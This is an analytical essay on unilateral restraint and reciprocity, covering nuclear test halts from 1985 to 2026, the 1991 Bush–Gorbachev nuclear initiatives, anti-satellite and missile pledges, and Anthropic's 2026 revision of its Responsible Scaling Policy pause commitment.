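Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint halt to all nuclear tests in a private letter to Ronald Reagan in June 1985. On 28 July, he wrote again to say that the Soviet Union would stop alone on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States refrained from testing too.

Gorbachev renewed the halt four times, the last time in January 1987, although the United States kept testing. He ended it only after an American test that February. It had lasted 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests, according to Bidgood and Revill. The halt was worded as conditional from the start, but in practice Gorbachev came close to following Osgood's advice to persist without a reply.

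Bidgood and Revill found several reasons for the American refusal. Many of Reagan's officials remembered 1961 and were determined, in the words of his adviser Jack Matlock, "never to be taken in again". Some also believed that the Soviet Union had tested unusually often just before the halt. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had no more tests to do and that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up.

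The United States was in the middle of the build-up that Reagan had begun in 1981 and had new warheads to test, while the Soviet Union had nearly finished its own modernisation. Some American officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back Reagan's missile defence programme, which included research on a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Their suspicion had some basis, since a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit discussed how limits on testing could reduce American advantages in such weapons.

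The way Gorbachev announced the halt made things worse. He told the public a day after he told Reagan, which Matlock described as the usual Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement. The White House used that day to invite Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, and it publicized the invitation just before Gorbachev's announcement. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction, and each government thought the other was acting for publicity.

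The evidence suggests that better verification or quieter diplomacy would not have persuaded the United States to stop testing. In 1986, the Soviet government let a private group of American scientists set up seismometers near its main test site, but the United States kept testing. Reagan had already decided in December 1985 that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. A government that takes this view has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, at least for testing, and more trust won't make it stop. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) goes further and argues that the Reagan administration used arms control to shift the nuclear balance in America's favour.

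Bidgood and Revill nevertheless credit the halt with reviving talks on testing. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and in September 1987 the governments agreed to begin formal negotiations. In 1988, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. Two treaties from the 1970s, which limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, took effect in December 1990.

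It is unclear how much of this Gorbachev's halt brought about. Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites in 1984, before Gorbachev took power, and his administration had wanted better verification of the two old treaties all along. The later agreements therefore look at least as much like Soviet acceptance of the American agenda as an American response to Soviet restraint. The halt may have had more effect on opinion. Bidgood and Revill cite research finding that it made the Soviet Union look more peaceful to the American public, to America's allies and to a few officials in Washington.

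### How the testing stopped

Gorbachev announced another one-year halt on 5 October 1991. He gave up much less this time, because the Soviet Union had last tested a year earlier and Kazakhstan had closed the Semipalatinsk site, the location of 456 Soviet tests, that August. Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union broke up, extended the halt.

France suspended its tests in April 1992. Supporters of a halt in the United States Congress could now point to two nuclear powers that had stopped, and that autumn they passed a law imposing a nine-month halt. The law allowed a limited number of tests after that, but none after September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush opposed the halt but signed the law, which was part of a spending bill that also paid for a giant physics laboratory in his home state of Texas. The United States had conducted its last test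 on 23 September. Britain had to stop as well, because it tested its weapons in Nevada.

China kept testing, including in October 1993, three months after Bill Clinton extended the American halt and asked other countries to show restraint. Clinton could have used this test as a reason to resume, but he extended the halt again. France resumed testing in September 1995 under a new president, Jacques Chirac, who wanted a final series before a permanent ban. He ended the series in January 1996 after six explosions and worldwide protests. China held its last test that July and then announced its own halt.

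In September 1996, the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The existing halts helped because the main powers had already shown that they could go without testing for a while. But the prospect of a ban also gave France and China a reason to hurry through the tests they still wanted, and other states that expect a limit to become permanent may likewise speed up their weapons work just before it takes effect.

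The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not. The American Senate voted it down in 1999. Most countries have behaved as if it were in force, though India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. In January 2026, the current period without a known nuclear explosion became the longest since 1945, as Lendon (2026) reported in *Good news*.

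### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025, Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It wasn't clear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that it routinely does so without exploding them. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests. A week later, Vladimir Putin responded by directing officials to begin preparing for nuclear tests, according to Lendon.

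In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, explained that the United States would not return to giant explosions in the atmosphere but was ready to match low-yield tests that it accused China and Russia of carrying out in secret. He said data from Kazakhstan pointed to a Chinese explosion on 22 June 2020. China called the allegations "outright lies". Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reports that an American research institute found no conclusive evidence in satellite images. The organisation that monitors the test ban had not detected a nuclear test either, but its network can observe only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb.

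A suspected explosion below that size could therefore be a real breach or a false alarm, and nobody could prove which. Like tit for tat, a policy of matching rivals works badly in these conditions, because one false alarm could start a round of real tests. A test whose size is in dispute is also difficult to match. Russia and China deny testing, so they would see an American explosion as the first breach.

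By September 2026, no country had announced that it would resume nuclear testing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, warned the General Assembly that one test could set off others, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Tonga's ratification had brought the number of parties to the test ban treaty to 179. Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023, which left it, like the United States, a signatory but not a party. Kommersant reported on 6 September that Russian officials blamed Washington for keeping the treaty out of force, and the newspaper considered the voluntary halt in testing to be in doubt.

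The United States may have more to lose than its rivals if testing resumes. It has carried out 1,030 tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 45 by China, so Chinese designers would probably learn more from another ten tests than American designers would.

### Why some halts found an answer

The table lists the main occasions on which one side stopped, or offered to stop, and asked another to do the same.

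| Halt or offer | The other side's testing at the time | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet halt, March 1958 | The United States was about to begin a series | The United States tested for seven more months |
| American and British halt, October 1958 | The Soviet Union was finishing a series | Matched within days |
| American and British offer on atmospheric tests, September 1961 | The Soviet Union had just begun a series | Refused |
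| American promise on atmospheric tests, June 1963 | The Soviet Union had finished its atmospheric series | Matched, then a treaty |
| Soviet halt, August 1985 | The United States was testing new warheads | The United States kept testing |
| Soviet halt, October 1991 | The United States had more tests planned | Congress imposed a halt a year later |
| Other powers' halts, from 1992 | China was testing new warheads | China stopped in 1996, after finishing |

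Governments generally stopped testing when they had few tests left that they badly wanted. If B has just finished a series and another would teach it little, racing alone might be worth only 2.5 to it, instead of the 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is worth 3, so B would rather stop. A government can therefore refuse a halt one year and accept it two years later without trusting its rival any more. This fits Khrushchev's refusal in 1961 and his acceptance in 1963.

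Some of the reasons American officials gave in 1985 look weaker beside the other cases. Kennedy announced his halt in a public speech, and Khrushchev still matched it, although earlier private contacts had made that easier. A burst of testing beforehand didn't prevent agreement in 1963 either, perhaps because both sides had just carried one out. The memory of 1961 was much fresher for Kennedy than for Reagan, and it led Kennedy to choose a halt he could check from a distance and end at once.

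Verification seems to affect how long a halt lasts more than whether anyone joins it. The Soviet Union matched the American halt of 1958 without inspectors, but the halt collapsed within three years. The ban on atmospheric tests, which is easy to monitor, has held between its original parties since 1963.

Seven cases can't establish any of this firmly. If three of the seven count as answered (October 1958, 1963 and 1991), a feature unrelated to the outcome that appears in three cases has a 1 in 35 chance of appearing in exactly those three. Someone who tries ten such features has about a 25% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly. The earlier cases also influenced the later ones, because leaders knew what had happened before. And it is easier to say that a government had finished its tests once it has stopped than to predict it beforehand.

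The best evidence that a halt can change a rival's behaviour would be a government that gave up tests it still wanted because the other side had stopped. The United States in 1992 comes closest, though Congress gave up the tests against the president's wishes.

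## Did rivals answer other restraint offered without a treaty?

A government that halts nuclear tests keeps its weapons. In the autumn of 1991, the American and Soviet leaders went further and gave up thousands of weapons, without a treaty and with hardly any negotiation. Rivals have been much less receptive to more recent offers of restraint on anti-satellite tests, intermediate-range missiles and long-range warheads.

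### Two speeches eight days apart

George H. W. Bush announced his cuts on television on 27 September 1991. He said he would make them whether or not the Soviet Union responded, but he listed the steps he hoped it would take. Susan Koch, who worked on the initiatives as a member of Bush's National Security Council staff, writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that only his proposals for talks and for a formal agreement depended on a Soviet response. By the end of the next day, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert, according to a longer study by Koch (2012). Gorbachev replied on 5 October with a list of his own.

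| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical weapons on land | Destroy all ground-launched weapons | Destroy artillery shells, mines and missile warheads; store air-defence warheads and destroy some |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Take them off ships and attack submarines, and destroy many | Take them off ships and attack submarines, and destroy some |
| Bombers | Take them off alert | Take them off alert and store their weapons |
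| Long-range missiles | Take those due for scrapping under START off alert | Take 503 off alert and retire three more submarines |
| New weapons | Cancel a short-range missile for bombers and the mobile MX and Midgetman | Cancel a short-range missile for bombers and a small mobile missile |

Gorbachev also halted nuclear tests for a year and promised to go below the START limits. He did not take up Bush's request to stop developing land-based missiles with several warheads.

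The Soviet Union had dissolved by the second exchange. On 28 January 1992, Bush ended the Midgetman programme altogether, limited the new B-2 bomber to 20 aircraft and stopped making new warheads for submarine missiles. Boris Yeltsin replied the next day. He confirmed Gorbachev's promises on Russia's behalf, stopped production of two types of heavy bomber and said Russia would destroy a third of its sea-based tactical warheads. A year later, the two presidents signed START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but never came into force.

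The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, which Koch describes as the country's largest reduction in so short a time. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, estimates that the two countries together withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service.

The initiatives also complicate Cooper's example of the Midgetman, which he cites as a bargaining chip that the United States actually gave up after START. START allowed both sides to have mobile missiles, and Bush cancelled the American ones without requiring Moscow to restrict its own, though he asked it to. The Midgetman may therefore have been a weapon the United States no longer needed.

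### What each side wanted to be rid of

In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within three days, but it left Bush and his advisers worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. A treaty would have taken too long. START had taken most of a decade to negotiate, and the Soviet Union broke up less than three months after Bush's speech.

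Bush also faced a federal deficit of more than $200 billion and had promised to cut spending. Bidgood and Revill quote Robert Gates, then Bush's deputy national security adviser, recalling that Bush asked whether "there was anything we could do militarily to save money" and show that the world had changed.

Many of the weapons had few defenders left. Some in the navy already wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships. (Cooper now wants a new nuclear cruise missile as leverage.) Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, privately called the planned nuclear missile for aircraft in Europe "a terrible program". Once the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, the shells and short-range missiles in Germany could no longer reach an enemy. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, thought such weapons reassured allies, but some of those allies were already pressing for their withdrawal.

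Many senior Soviet officials doubted that Bush's offer was genuine, according to the diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser. The prospect of saving money may have helped to persuade them. Vitaly Kataev, an official who dealt with the defence industry, calculated on 16 October that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles, which Bidgood and Revill convert to about $263 million in 1991 dollars. The dollar figure is a poor guide to what the savings meant in Moscow because the rouble was collapsing, but Bidgood and Revill consider the savings a significant part of the military budget. Soviet officials also considered scrapping all their nuclear bombers, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused.

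### The price of having no inspectors

The initiatives were political promises, with no legal force and no inspections. Neither government had to say how many tactical weapons it had or let the other watch it destroy them. In 2004, the American official Stephen Rademaker complained that Russia had not fully kept its promises. Russian diplomats answered that these had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration accused Russia of violating the initiatives. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) considers compliance hard to establish. Russia still has far more tactical weapons than the United States.

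Such a promise is also easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia said it had begun moving tactical warheads to Belarus, and no treaty prevented the move.

The lack of verification mattered less in 1991 than it does now. Bush mainly wanted Soviet warheads moved to fewer and safer places before the Soviet Union broke up, and he could get most of that even if Moscow kept more warheads than it admitted. If he had insisted on counting them first, he might have got a better agreement, but too late for the Soviet government to carry it out.

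### A promise not to destroy satellites

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies straight up from the Earth and destroys a satellite by hitting it. The debris can stay in orbit for years and damage other satellites. China destroyed one of its own satellites this way in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in November 2021. In April 2022, US Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of these missiles and invited other countries to make the same promise.

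More than 30 countries, including Canada, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, South Korea and Australia, joined the United States in promising not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. None of the countries that joined it had ever conducted such a test. In December 2022, the United Nations General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the promise. Russia and China voted against and India abstained. These three were the only other countries that had conducted such tests, and none of them made the promise.

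The promise required little sacrifice from the United States. The country had shown in a 2008 test that a missile-defence interceptor fired from a ship could hit a satellite, and it could still test interceptors against missiles. It could also keep anti-satellite weapons and develop other kinds. Russia and China objected to these gaps and wanted a treaty against weapons in space instead.

Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, attributes opposition to a measure's sponsor as much as to its content. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, he argues that Russia and China are more likely to oppose a sensible measure if the United States proposes it, and he suggests that countries outside the rivalry propose it instead. The United States, in turn, has voted against Russia's own initiative, a promise not to be the first to put weapons in space. Russia has brought it to the General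 Assembly every year since 2014 and was still gaining supporters in 2025.

In the three years after the American promise, none of the four countries destroyed another satellite. That is weak evidence that the promise influenced them, because eleven years passed between the American test and the Indian one without any promise. A state with many satellites also has its own reasons to avoid debris. But a rival can refuse to make a promise and still behave much as if it had. Zhao gives the example of China, which resists a formal agreement to notify the United States of missile launches but now gives notice of some of them.

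### Russia's halt on intermediate-range missiles

In February 2019, the Trump administration announced it was leaving the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles because Russia had deployed the 9M729, a cruise missile the treaty banned. The next day, Vladimir Putin said Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there.

The United States and its allies rejected Russia's offer almost at once, saying Russia was already breaking it. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, cites reports from that year that Russia had four battalions armed with the 9M729. The Americans had no comparable missiles on land because the treaty had forbidden them, so a halt on both sides would have left only Russia with such missiles. Leonid Brezhnev had made a similar offer in 1982, when he stopped adding SS-20s in the European part of the Soviet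 Union, and NATO refused it for much the same reason.

In October 2020, Putin tried to answer the objection by proposing inspections to confirm that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In exchange, Russian inspectors would visit American missile-defence sites in Poland and Romania. The Kaliningrad inspections would not have covered any battalions elsewhere. In January 2022, the United States said it was willing to discuss limits on such missiles, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

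By then the United States was also developing missiles. In 2024, it took its new Typhon launcher to the Philippines for exercises and announced that it would periodically station such weapons in Germany. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine that November. On 4 August 2025, the Russian foreign ministry ended the halt and complained that NATO had never responded to its call to do the same, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Ends Voluntary Ban on Intermediate-Range Missile Deployments* (2025). By the end of the year, the Oreshnik was in Belarus.

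Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian missile expert who also contributed to the annex, thinks the halt slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat. He says Russia made no deployments "of any meaningful scale" between 2019 and mid-2025. That is hard to reconcile with the reports of four battalions, and perhaps a fifth since then, unless one counts only new types of missile. He acknowledges that Russia may simply have been unable to build more. Even if the halt limited Russian deployments, it gave NATO no reason to think Russia was giving anything up.

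### Keeping the limits of an expired treaty

Putin made his other offer on 22 September 2025, saying Russia would keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026 if the United States did the same. Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, but in January he told *The New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). The day before the treaty ended, his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that real arms control was impossible without China (Kimball, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, 2026). Trump then turned the offer down.

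Russia kept to the limits anyway. The Arms Control Association reported that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would do so only as long as the United States did, and that he expected the Americans to stay within the limits for the foreseeable future. According to TribLive's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, his statement followed an Axios report that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal deal. In March, Stefanovich thought both countries seemed to be observing the limits informally.

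The offer therefore did not produce a reciprocal pledge, but it may have worked as tacit bargaining. Nobody outside the two governments can be sure, because inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended the treaty's data exchanges in 2023. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside the missiles.

A modest limit can hold despite poor verification if breaking it gains little. In the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating alone is worth 4, a state will keep its word only if the chance of being caught is at least one in three. If a few dozen extra warheads would make cheating worth only 3.2, a chance of about 9% is enough to deter it. The same limit would be much harder to keep if either side wanted to add hundreds of warheads.

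The arrangement was no firmer by late 2026. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that on 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the lack of a treaty extremely dangerous and urged new talks, and that Moscow still said its offer had gone unanswered. The Shenzhen summit a month later set no timetable for the dialogue it promised, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The year that Putin originally offered ends in February 2027.

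### Four conditions for a reply

In a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Bidgood and Revill draw practical advice from three cases: the 1969 renunciation of biological weapons, the 1985 test halt and the 1991 initiatives. A state that wants its restraint reciprocated should act when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation, and should choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. To build trust, it should tell its rival privately first. To prepare the way for a treaty, it should visibly carry out its promise even if nobody responds. Bidgood and Revill accept that three cases can't prove any of this, but the later offers allow a rough test.

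| Restraint | Similar stage of modernisation? | Hard to reverse? | Did the main rivals match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons, 1969 | No, the Soviet programme was about to grow | Yes | In a treaty, but not in practice |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | No | No | No |
| American nuclear cuts, 1991 | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Russian missile halt, 2019 | No | No | No |
| American anti-satellite promise, 2022 | Roughly | No | They made no promise |
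| Russian New START offer, 2025 | No, Russia was further along | No | Apparently, but without a promise |

The first condition does fairly well, but it has only one success among Bidgood and Revill's own cases, in 1991, and even there they write that the influence of weapons development "remains unclear". The New START offer suggests changing the condition slightly, because what the rival would have to give up now may matter more than whether the two programmes are in step. Russia had replaced more of its old missiles than the United States had, yet the Americans apparently stayed within the limits, perhaps because their new missiles weren't ready and they gave up little by complying in the meantime.

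The advice about private notice rests on a single comparison, and the timing supports it only weakly. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan one day before announcing his test halt in 1985, and Reagan's officials dismissed it as a stunt. Bush told Gorbachev about his cuts only hours before his speech, and Gorbachev matched them. Bush sent a diplomat to explain the plan and then telephoned Gorbachev himself, but the two men already knew and trusted each other. Bidgood and Revill can't tell whether Gorbachev matched the cuts because of the personal approach, that relationship or the size of the cuts. As far as they could find, Nixon gave Moscow no notice in 1969.

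A step can be hard to reverse without being much of a sacrifice. The United States couldn't easily rebuild the shells and germ weapons it destroyed, but it no longer wanted them. The 1969 and 1991 cases therefore support making restraint permanent, but they provide little evidence on whether it should also involve sacrifice. Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988 were a real sacrifice, and NATO gave nothing in return.

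The best evidence for keeping a promise that no rival has answered is the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, after which the United States destroyed its stocks and a treaty followed. The 1991 nuclear initiatives hardly tested this approach, because Gorbachev replied within eight days. Russia's missile halt shows the harm of breaking a promise, since NATO believed Russia had already broken this one before making it. But keeping a promise isn't enough to win a reply. The United States kept its promise on anti-satellite tests, and Russia, China and India did not reciprocate.

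### Goodwill or convenience?

The one prompt and generous reply among these cases came when both sides had weapons they wanted to get rid of. Each side may then be better off without the weapon whatever the other does, so we can learn little about trust from a matching halt. If so, Bush's first step might have affected only when the cuts happened.

Even if the Soviet Union would have made the same cuts eventually, Bush almost certainly caused them to come when they did. If there was a 60% chance that it would have made them within two years without any American move, and it was equally likely to act at any time in that period, the chance of its acting in the eight days after Bush's speech was only about 1%. The Soviet Union was in its last months, so a delay of two years could have been disastrous.

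It is less clear that Bush won them through goodwill. Chernyaev's colleagues doubted the offer even though Bush had promised to destroy weapons without conditions, and Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival needs a fair amount of trust to read such a signal correctly. But by moving first, Bush may have helped Gorbachev deal with any resistance from his generals, who could no longer argue after 27 September that they would be giving up weapons while the Americans kept theirs.

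If goodwill had been the main motive, each side should have begun to give up weapons it still valued. Gorbachev tested this in his reply by proposing that both countries destroy all their tactical naval weapons and put the nuclear bombs and missiles of their tactical aircraft into central storage. But NATO still wanted some American bombs in Europe, and Bush did not agree to the proposal.

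## Can an AI company keep a promise to pause while competitors advance?

In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev mostly gave up weapons they no longer much wanted, but an AI company that stops improving its models gives up what its customers pay for. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it withdrew most of that promise, arguing that a pause by one company could make the world less safe.

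### The promise of 2023 and its escape clauses

Anthropic called the promise its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version sorted AI models into safety levels, based on those laboratories use for dangerous microbes. A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if it would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed a limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for their level.

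The pledge was triggered by AI capabilities and made little reference to competitors. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund found one narrow exception in the original text. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

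Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Under version 2.0, it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would first have to judge that its own contribution to the risk was small. It would also have to admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the American government to regulate them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

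| Version | What would trigger a pause | What if competitors went ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Models outrunning the safeguards for their level | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | A model passing a danger threshold before the required safeguards were ready | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed the threshold without equivalent ones |
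| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | A very powerful model, if Anthropic had a clear lead or all its close competitors were demonstrably safe | Anthropic makes no promise to delay |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also lists smaller changes. In March 2025, the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. That May, it decided that ASL-3 security didn't have to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders, and it first put ASL-3 protections into use the same month. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes, but the changes showed that it could edit the terms of its promise shortly before they applied.

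### What replaced the pledge

In Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections in the first group and moved the most demanding measures to the second. These included security strong enough to stop hostile governments from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works.

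Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models and explaining why it had decided to go ahead. These reports can also cover models that only its own staff use. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve what it calls a highly capable model, roughly one that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with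 such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic would then wait until it was at least as safe as they were.

If Anthropic led by four months and considered any lead over one month significant, the first commitment would hold it back for at most three months while its rivals kept going. Neither commitment covers the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic promises to explain itself in that situation, and since April it has said it might pause even when neither commitment applies.

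The two commitments also depend on information that Anthropic may not have. It concedes that it often won't be able to tell whether either situation has arisen, because developers hide how capable their unreleased models are. Anthropic does this too. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

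### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He is married to the company's president. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that a voluntary pause was never a core aim. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safety, to try out measures that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He points out that METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause for companies whose competitors rushed ahead.

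Karnofsky thinks the policy worked well when its goals were difficult but possible. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This required many busy teams to cooperate, and he doubts they would have done so without a public goal. But Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next capability level within two years, and that level would probably have required protection against theft by the best-resourced governments. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time except by pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could either gamble on unlikely solutions or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

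The roadmap is his alternative, and it has had some success. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding flaws in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It expected to need until January 2027 but finished on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. However, Anthropic both sets its goals and judges whether it has met them, so finishing three months early could reflect an easy goal as well as hard work.

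Karnofsky's second argument is that stopping alone would hand the lead to others. He expects companies close behind Anthropic to see a pause as an opportunity and to find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He adds, in line with the case for bargaining chips, that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, because a company that has dropped out has less to offer.

Karnofsky also doesn't expect a pause to work as a warning, because there may be a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't show that they are dangerous either. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out a serious risk. More than nine months later, after a large experiment, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused at such a point might seem to be raising a false alarm. Karnofsky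 can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but he doesn't think anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a promise.

Karnofsky and his employer, Anthropic, describe the underlying problem differently. Anthropic blames a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers held back but each fears doing so alone. That is a good reason to offer competitors a reciprocal pledge. Karnofsky says he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem and that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit it. He may mean that some rivals would keep racing even if everyone else stopped. If so, those rivals would refuse a reciprocal pledge, and only governments could make them stop.

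### When a trigger is too expensive to pull

His most original argument is that the old policy discouraged honesty, because a company that declared its model dangerous might have had to stop work. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. Williams and Freund report that this argument was one of Anthropic's two main justifications for version 3.0 of the policy.

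Suppose a company would lose 10 points in a scandal if it failed to declare that its model had passed a threshold. If it would lose only 1 point by declaring, through extra paperwork and safeguards, it does better to declare once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the model has passed. If declaring means a pause that would lose it 8 points, it will wait until the chance is above 80%. A stricter promise may therefore lead the company to declare later.

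OpenAI grades its models by the harm they could do, and Critical is the highest grade. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached this grade for hacking, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It confirmed the grade on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. OpenAI was willing to announce that a model had reached its highest grade when this did not require a long halt.

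METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said the "dramatic acceleration" that Anthropic had defined seemed to have happened already, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

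Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. The company did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It had also rewritten the threshold's definition in April and July because the threshold was hard to put into practice.

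The company did declare that it had reached the threshold, which it might not have done if a declaration had still required an automatic pause. But even without that requirement, it made the declaration only after outsiders had looked at its data. Milder consequences may help, but someone outside the company still needs to do the measuring.

The old promise came close to taking effect. On Karnofsky's reading, version 2.2 would have required a pause or slowdown once Anthropic declared that a model could dramatically accelerate AI research. In November, less than nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic announced that it had met a revised form of that threshold. When people asked Karnofsky in February why the company hadn't waited until the last possible moment to drop the promise, he replied that it might come relatively soon.

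### The people who relied on it

Critics of version 3.0 argue that Anthropic benefited from a promise it then withdrew. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had defended the policy in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) and elsewhere told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects these exchanges and argues that the promise won Anthropic support from people who would otherwise have opposed its work.

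Hubinger replies that he claimed only that Anthropic had drawn clear lines, not that it would never move them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding promise, but he regrets that they treat any loosening as dishonourable. The written policy partly supports both sides. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, but a reader of the 2023 text would have expected the company to carry on without safeguards only in an emergency.

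Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it but wrong to have published it. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its word. Williams and Freund also preferred an open withdrawal to a promise the company would break or get out of when the time came.

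Williams, Freund and Mowshowitz are more worried about what other companies will conclude. Eleven had adopted similar policies after Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will drop their own commitments without publishing the reports that Anthropic offered in exchange. Mowshowitz expects "the others are worse" to become an excuse for almost any risk. He also thinks a company that says cooperation is impossible makes its rivals less willing to make the sacrifices that cooperation requires.

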